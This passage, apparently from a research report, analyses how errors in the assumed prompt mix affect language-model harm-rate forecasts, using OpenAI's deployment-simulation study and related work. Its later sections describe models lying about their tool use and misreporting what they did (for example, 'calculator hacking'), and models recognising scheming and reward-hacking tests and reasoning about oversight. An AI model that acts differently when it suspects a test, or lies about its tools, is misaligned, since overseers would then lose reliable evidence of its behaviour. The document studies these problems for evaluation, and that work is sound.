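Every method so far reweights prompts that the evaluator already has, so none can predict the effect of adding a kind that is missing, such as the Welsh prompts in the earlier example. Lemaître and colleagues therefore require the changed distribution to stay within the range of the old one. Namkoong and colleagues define their stability measure only for such shifts, which they argue is a minor restriction in practice because they usually study a single numerical loss that can take a wide range of values. The argument is weaker for prompts, because a new product feature can let users send kinds of input that were impossible before.

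Suppose a developer gives a chatbot access to users' email, and prompts that use the feature come to make up 5% of traffic. If their harm rate is 300 per 100,000, the overall rate becomes

0.95 × 31.35 + 0.05 × 300 = 44.8 per 100,000.

The formula is also linear, but the figure of 300 doesn't come from the old sample. Adding a second-order term or estimating the gradient more accurately wouldn't help the developer find that number.

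*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that evaluation under changed conditions always needs some assumption about the type and degree of change. It groups methods by whether the evaluator has labelled, unlabelled or no data from the new conditions. A developer planning a launch usually has none. A limited release to a few thousand users would supply unlabelled prompts, which are enough to estimate the new share of each kind of request and to notice unfamiliar kinds. Grading the responses would then provide the missing harm rates.

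### Users who change their prompts in response to the model

The gradient treats the prompt distribution p(x) and the harm function h(x) as separate. But people attempting misuse look at the model's answer before deciding what to send next, so if the developer retrains the model to refuse more often, p(x) changes along with h(x).

Suppose each person attempting misuse tries up to five times and stops after the first success. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, 67% of these people eventually succeed. If the developer halves the chance to 10%, an analysis with a fixed prompt mix predicts that harm from misuse will fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000. But the same people now make about a fifth more attempts, and 41% still succeed, so the harm falls only to about 12 per 100,000.

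People may also find wordings that succeed more often. If a new phrasing spreads and raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, R rises to 51.3 per 100,000, the same as if the number of attempts had doubled. The category shares do not change. Angell and colleagues found in their paraphrase experiment that ordinary rewording can raise the risk that much even without an attacker.

If the number of attempts and their success rate both double, R rises to 91.3. Adding the two separate increases to the original rate gives only 71.3, which is too low because the two changes multiply. The changes are also likely to occur together, since successful methods may well attract more users.

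### Features that are harmful in combination

The same multiplication can occur with ordinary features. Suppose 1% of prompts give the model a web-search tool and, independently, 1% ask about a private individual. Only prompts with both features lead to harmful responses, such as revealing someone's home address, and half of them do. These prompts add 5 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts.

If both features become ten times as common, their contribution rises to 500 per 100,000. A linear prediction from their shares gives 95, because it adds 45 for each feature and ignores the growth in their overlap. Adding the cross term gives exactly 500 in this case. But a sample of 100,000 prompts would contain only about ten with both features, and about five of those would get harmful responses, so the evaluator could estimate the cross term only to within about 45%. With 40 features there are 780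 pairs, and most would have no harmful cases from which to estimate a cross term.

Many statisticians object to derivatives mainly because inputs can interact. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) argue that a proper analysis must let all uncertain inputs vary together over their whole range. They group derivative methods with those that change one factor at a time, and use a cube to show how little of the input space such methods explore. Moving one factor at a time from the centre of the cube to its faces never reaches the corners. All the points visited lie within a ball inside the cube, and in ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube's volume.

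They make an exception for models proven to be linear. If R is the sum of each category's share times a fixed harm rate, it is linear in the shares, so the gradient predicts it exactly even at the corners, however many categories there are. The objection applies once the evaluator shifts several overlapping features, uses log-odds, or doubts the harm rates. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) similarly warns that rankings from local methods are typically valid only near the assumed values.

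### What a global analysis would add

Global sensitivity analysis assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain assumption, then divides the resulting variance in R among the assumptions. The best-known measures are Sobol' indices. An assumption's main index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the evaluator learned the assumption's true value. Its total index also includes its interactions with other assumptions, so a total index well above the main index means the assumption matters mostly in combination with others.

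In the web-search example, suppose each of the two shares could be wrong by a factor of ten (two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale). Each share alone then accounts for 21% of the variance in R and their interaction accounts for the other 58%, but neither gradient would show this breakdown.

For the four prompt categories, the global analysis changes the results less and leaves their order the same. Both calculations use the earlier plausible errors, a factor of 1.2 for misuse attempts, 5 for dual-use prompts and 2 for emotionally sensitive prompts, with ordinary prompts filling the remainder. The gradients attribute 77% of the variance to the dual-use share and 20% to the misuse share. Sobol' indices give 90% and 9%, because a fivefold rise in dual-use prompts adds far more harm than a fivefold fall removes.

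The usual argument against global methods is that they require too much computation. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, used two million runs of a ten-parameter model of metal strength to get reference values for its Sobol' indices. They matched those values with 1,000 runs by fitting an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model.

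This argument is weak for changes in the prompt mix. Once the evaluator has a harm rate for each combination of features, a "run" is a weighted sum, so even a million runs require no new responses. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent, 2019) applies the same idea to expensive simulations whose input distributions are themselves uncertain. It draws one sample and reweights it for each distribution under consideration, which requires the sample to cover all of them.

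The main obstacle to using Sobol' indices is that, unlike gradients, they require a probability distribution over the assumptions, so every index depends on how wrong the developer thinks each share could be. Standard Sobol' indices also require the errors to be independent, but one classifier may cause several of them. For dependent inputs, Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values, which divide the variance among correlated assumptions so that the parts still add up to the total. If the developer can justify the ranges of error, this global calculation is better than multiplying gradients by plausible errors, and it takes almost no extra computation. If the ranges are guesses, the resulting percentages look more precise than they are, and reporting the gradients alone is less misleading.

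### When to write a scenario instead

An explicit scenario is the only one of these tools that can include a new kind of prompt or a new way of attacking the model. The evaluator describes a specific future, collects or writes the prompts users would send in it, and measures the harm rate on them. This requires new model responses, and it covers only the futures that someone thought of.

Scenarios also help to rule out unrealistic worst cases. In the laboratory-testing example, Thams and colleagues first allowed any change in testing. The worst case cut the model's accuracy from 75% to 16%, but it required doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting how differently testing could change for the two groups raised the worst-case accuracy to 50%, with no patients tested. The worst case looked believable, at 69%, only when testing rose or fell together for both groups, by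 at most 20 percentage points. Thams and colleagues propose showing each worst case to experts in the field and tightening the limits until it is realistic.

Automated search can supply some of the prompts that people overlook. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that moves through increasingly severe outcomes and estimates the probability of each under a stated reference distribution of prompts. The method found prompts that made ten open-weight models and two frontier models use excessive amounts of computing. The estimated probabilities apply to the reference distribution, though, so a developer would still have to judge how often users send similar prompts.

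A scenario for the email feature can take little work. If the developer tolerates 50 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts overall and expects the feature to account for 5% of prompts, the new prompts can have a harm rate of up to about 404 per 100,000. If about 740 representative test prompts produced no harmful responses, the 95% upper limit on the feature's harm rate would be about that level. The developer would do better to write those prompts than to refine the gradients from the old sample, which contains no email prompts.

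## Is the prompt mix the largest source of error in practice?

It depends on where the prompts come from. When a developer forecasts harm rates from recent user conversations, the largest errors have come from failing to reproduce the deployed system accurately rather than from changes in what users send. The prompt mix is probably the largest source of error when an evaluation set replaces user conversations. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a score-function gradient of a language model's harm rate with respect to the prompt mix. The most useful evidence comes from OpenAI, which forecast harm rates and checked the forecasts after release.

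### Forecasting a release from real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation through that message (here called the opening), and have the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply using fixed instructions. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model.

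The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, third-party software, conversations with attachments, temporary chats, OpenAI employees and the coding agent Codex. The main forecasts therefore describe ordinary chat and cover little of the work that people hand to agents.

Williams and colleagues forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty.

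| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts and three releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

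A forecast that takes much less compute did about as well overall. It assumes each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the previous one. Calculated from the published rates, its median error for GPT-5.4 was also about 1.5. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so common behaviours have a large effect on the average. Simulation did worst relative to the other forecast on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that behaviour, simulation would have had the better average.

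Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the "no change" forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison favours simulation because the error of the "no change" forecast is the change itself, so the behaviours that changed most are also those where that forecast did worst. A developer can't select behaviours this way before release, though large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

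Some of the forecasts were also made after the release. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on March 6, 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened a rival forecast based on difficult test prompts, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made simulation look worse against both rivals. Its advantage over difficult prompts fell from 8 of 9 categories to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this test isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

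### What caused the misses

A forecast of the harm rate can be wrong because of errors in p, the mix of prompts, or in h, the risk on each prompt. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4, this time on openings from its own deployment.

Comparing that run with real GPT-5.4 traffic isolates errors in h. Both use the same model and the same source of openings, so the remaining difference comes from the simulated environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. Comparing the run with the original forecast isolates errors in p, because the two differ only in their openings, which date from GPT-5.4's deployment in the run and GPT-5.2's in the forecast.

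If only the openings had changed, the largest error across the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. This error and most of the other large ones came mainly from the environment.

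The prompt mix did not cause the calculator-hacking miss, so no gradient with respect to the mix could have predicted it. A developer who ranked every assumption about users and carefully checked the top-ranked one would still have been wrong by a factor of about 20.

Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation ran the model through different software from that used to serve users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model therefore simulated the tools. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose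 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access.

Preparing the data can also alter the result. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause some to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than for another. It calls the whole pipeline experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant.

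A factor of 2.5 is still large enough for the prompt mix to matter. In the four-category example, multiplying R by 2.5 raises it from 31 to 78 per 100,000, the same increase as if misuse attempts rose from 0.1% to about 0.34% of traffic. For a developer that tolerates a rate of at most 50 per 100,000, that would be well over the limit.

The 2.5 also comes from a fairly easy case. The older openings date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the check used traffic from March 12 to 26, 2026. The product was the same and the two models were closely related. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

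The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of users. An opening includes the model's earlier replies, so openings from GPT-5.4's deployment differ partly because GPT-5.4 wrote those replies. In a harm-rate analysis, user messages and model replies both belong to the prompt distribution, but only the user messages involve an assumption about what people want. A developer who attributed the whole difference to users would overlook the model's contribution.

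### How fast prompts change

A second result from the study makes the prompt mix look more important. Williams and colleagues tracked each behaviour weekly while the same model was in use. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. For the behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and where a new model changes a rate so little, even moderate drift in traffic can change it more than the model does. The rare, very large errors have causes other than traffic drift.

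Some of the weekly drift is probably unrelated to users. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during these periods, which alters the responses. Chance also contributes. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve with no change in the traffic.

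Usage statistics show that the mix of prompts changes quickly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as they are on average.

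Slower changes have identifiable causes too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between two of Anthropic's reports, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. School holidays explain part of the fall, since coursework dropped by 12 percentage points in countries on a break and by 5 in countries where term continued. A Super Bowl advertising campaign also brought in many first-time users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

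Prompts can also move out of the sampled product. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to automated workflows that call the model through its API. A sample of Claude.ai chats would then show a fall in coding, even if the total number of coding prompts had risen.

These figures don't measure harm, and a large change in topics can have a small effect on the harm rate. If personal prompts were twice as likely as other prompts to get a harmful response, the shift from weekday to weekend traffic would raise the harm rate by about a tenth. In the four-category example, doubling misuse attempts from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic raises it by 64%, even though the weekend shift is about a hundred times larger in KL divergence. The published statistics cover topics, ages and countries but don't give the share of misuse attempts, so they don't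 show how fast that share, the most important one, changes.

Seasonal drift affects the choice of sampling window. Williams and colleagues used a long window to average over the seasons, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. However, a developer who sampled only the two days before the tax deadline would have measured an unusual mix very precisely. Sampling whole weeks at least removes the weekend effect.

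### Difficult prompts as forecasts

OpenAI's older method tests each model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Williams and colleagues checked whether these tests at least predict if the rate in real use will rise or fall. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

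The gap is partly an artefact of one category, extremism. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were in this category, where no model failed the test, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right 9 times and simulation 8. Still, a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting, and a developer would not have known beforehand that extremism was about to become more than five times as common with GPT-5.4.

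Difficult prompts are a worse measure of how often harm occurs, because models fail on them far more often than in actual use. To turn test results into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line for that category predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The true rate was 11.4, about 16 times the forecast.

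### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real use, simulation and several standard tests. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's private reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested.

| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
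|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The judges mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations they misjudged often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

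A recognisable test doesn't necessarily give the wrong answer. SWE-Bench and AIME are almost always recognisable, yet the monitors never found the model reasoning that either was a test of its alignment. The problem looks most serious for scheming tests, where the monitors also judged that the model's suspicion of being tested had often influenced what it did. The study didn't measure how much this lowered the harm rate.

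Rewriting prompts to resemble real use helps a little. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a simple classifier to score this resemblance. Targeted rewriting raised the share of prompts that passed as real from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random rewording raised it only to 15.1%.

Prompts within a test set hardly differ in how much they look like a test, so the gradient can't measure the effect of that resemblance, and weighting by topic or language won't correct for it. Difficult prompts taken from real conversations largely avoid this problem, as OpenAI notes, so models recognizing a test probably doesn't explain why these prompts give poor forecasts. The likelier reason is that they were selected for past failures.

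### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic.

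This is a harder test of the prompt mix than the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because the conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had volunteered to share them. Using them increased the error by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, so for ordinary chat a rough, outdated prompt mix is far better than none.

Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the check to five models and 19 categories, and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts with this margin of error can separate a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but they are too imprecise to determine whether a rate of 31 will stay below 50.

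For six behaviours connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. That ratio can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6 that they report for all forms of misalignment together, so a few extreme errors probably account for it. It is easier to believe that the errors are larger for these behaviours than that they are 37 times as large, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

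This looks like the overlap problem, since reweighting short chats cannot produce a long session with tools. But the prompt mix may not explain all of the error. One of the six behaviours, calculator hacking, was also forecast badly when the simulation used recent traffic, because of the environment.

Comparisons between models may be less sensitive to the mix than the rates are. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, despite using very different prompts. The agreement was weaker for closely related models. For pairs drawn from three OpenAI models, the WildChat results correctly showed which had the lower rate 63.9%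 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to check for dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the answer alone contains little evidence of concealed uncertainty.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

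Deployment simulation can't detect a bad grader. If the grader misses half of all harassment, it does so in both the forecast and the check after release, so the two still agree. The reported accuracy therefore measures only how well the simulation predicts graded harm.

In Zhang's experiment, rewording the grader's instructions changed DeepSeek V3's harmful rate from 13.3% to 37.5%, a factor of 2.8, slightly more than the largest error from changed openings in OpenAI's study. All 12 versions of the instructions used the same definition of harm. Some had the grader assess a response claim by claim and others had it judge the response as a whole, but these deliberate differences mattered less than incidental wording. Among versions with the same structure and framing, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

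The wording affected some models' rates much more than others. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranged from 4.8% to 21.9%. Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 with some wordings and more dangerous with others. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment can't show which wording is right.

The effect of the grader also depends on the prompt mix. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test, were by far the most sensitive to the grader's wording, and no other category moved by more than 5.4 percentage points. On a service where few people ask for song lyrics or book chapters, most of the grader problem that Zhang found would disappear. An evaluator could measure the grader's effect by computing the gradients with two reasonable wordings. If the order of the categories changes, the evaluator should work on the grader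 before refining the estimated shares.

Zhang's prompts were all requests for something harmful, so rewording could matter more or less on ordinary traffic. GPT-5 flagged about twice as much harm as people did, which suggests an error of similar size. Grading errors of a factor of two or three therefore seem realistic, about as large as the largest effect of changed openings and well above the typical one.

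### The nearest existing uses of the gradient

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to a direct application. They estimate how often a model still fails after training meant to prevent the failure. Their θ is a number, α, that changes the model rather than an assumption about users. The model is the newly trained one at α = −1 and the original at α = 0. Higher values move it further away from the new training, until failures become common enough to count.

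They sample responses at a high setting, keep the failures and average their scores. This average is the slope of the log failure rate, by the same identity that makes d log R/dθ the average score among harmful cases. A response's score is a sum over its words. Each word contributes how much more likely it was under the original model than under the newly trained one, relative to the average over the alternatives. They then use the slope to extrapolate back to the settings where failures are rare.

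In the main example, a model writes code that compares secret passwords, and a response fails if the code's running time could leak information about the secret. A batch of 1,024 responses at a setting of 4.5 contained 124 failures, enough to estimate both the failure rate and its slope. Combining this approach with importance sampling gave estimates within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 test cases.

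This shows that a score-function slope from about a hundred failures can be useful on a real language model. But it is a slope of h, because Reichherzer and colleagues draw the prompts independently of α, so the prompts contribute nothing to the score. Their extrapolation doesn't apply to assumptions about users either. It relies on the logarithm of the failure rate being roughly linear in α, whereas the harm rate itself is linear in a category's share.

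*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varies the prompt mix by combining two sets of questions and giving one of them a weight of 10%, 52% or 90%. It does not compute a gradient. The estimated reliability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, because it did about equally well on both sets. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set correctly and 55% of the other, so a simple weighted average of its scores falls from 87% to 59% as the weight of the harder set rises from 10% to 90%. The covariance formula predicts this difference between the models. However, the study measured correct answers, and harm is usually much rarer and more concentrated than error.

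### Does a representative sample make the gradient unnecessary?

A developer with recent conversations doesn't have to assume what share of them are misuse attempts, because a random sample contains them in the right proportion, along with every other feature, including those nobody thought to label. If outdated openings throw the estimate off by a factor of 2.5 at most, the developer might do better to spend the effort on a more faithful simulation. The evidence supports this for a routine update to an existing chatbot.

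Williams and colleagues accept the usual reply that future traffic will differ from past traffic, but the gradient helps with only some of the differences. If a new tool brings in prompts unlike any in the sample, both the forecast and the gradient fail. The gradient is useful when familiar prompts become more or less common, for instance when a campaign brings in casual users or a product opens in a country where misuse is more frequent. A forecast of 31 per 100,000 is more informative if it comes with the rate expected if misuse attempts doubled.

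The analysis takes little extra work when the developer has already graded the responses, though the prompts would still have to be labelled. At the rates observed for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 440 cases of harassment and 26 of self-harm. That would be plenty of cases to rank the assumptions about harassment, but only enough to identify the one or two that matter most for self-harm. Behaviours too rare for such a sample would need special sampling methods.

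Outside evaluators, by contrast, have no representative sample, but public data on ChatGPT can narrow their assumptions somewhat. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives topic shares from July 2024 to September 2026, but leaves out business accounts and Codex. An outsider could reweight WildChat to match recent topic shares, then use the gradient to find which remaining assumptions matter. Nobody appears to have tested whether this brings the average error below 2.44.

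OpenAI could test the gradient with data it already has. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from two periods, so they know how far each harm rate moved when only the openings changed. An analyst could label the features of both sets, compute the gradients from the older set, and multiply them by the measured changes in the features to predict how far each rate would move. If the predictions matched the observed movements, the gradient would have passed its first direct test on a language model. If they didn't, the rates probably moved because of changes in features that nobody had labelled.
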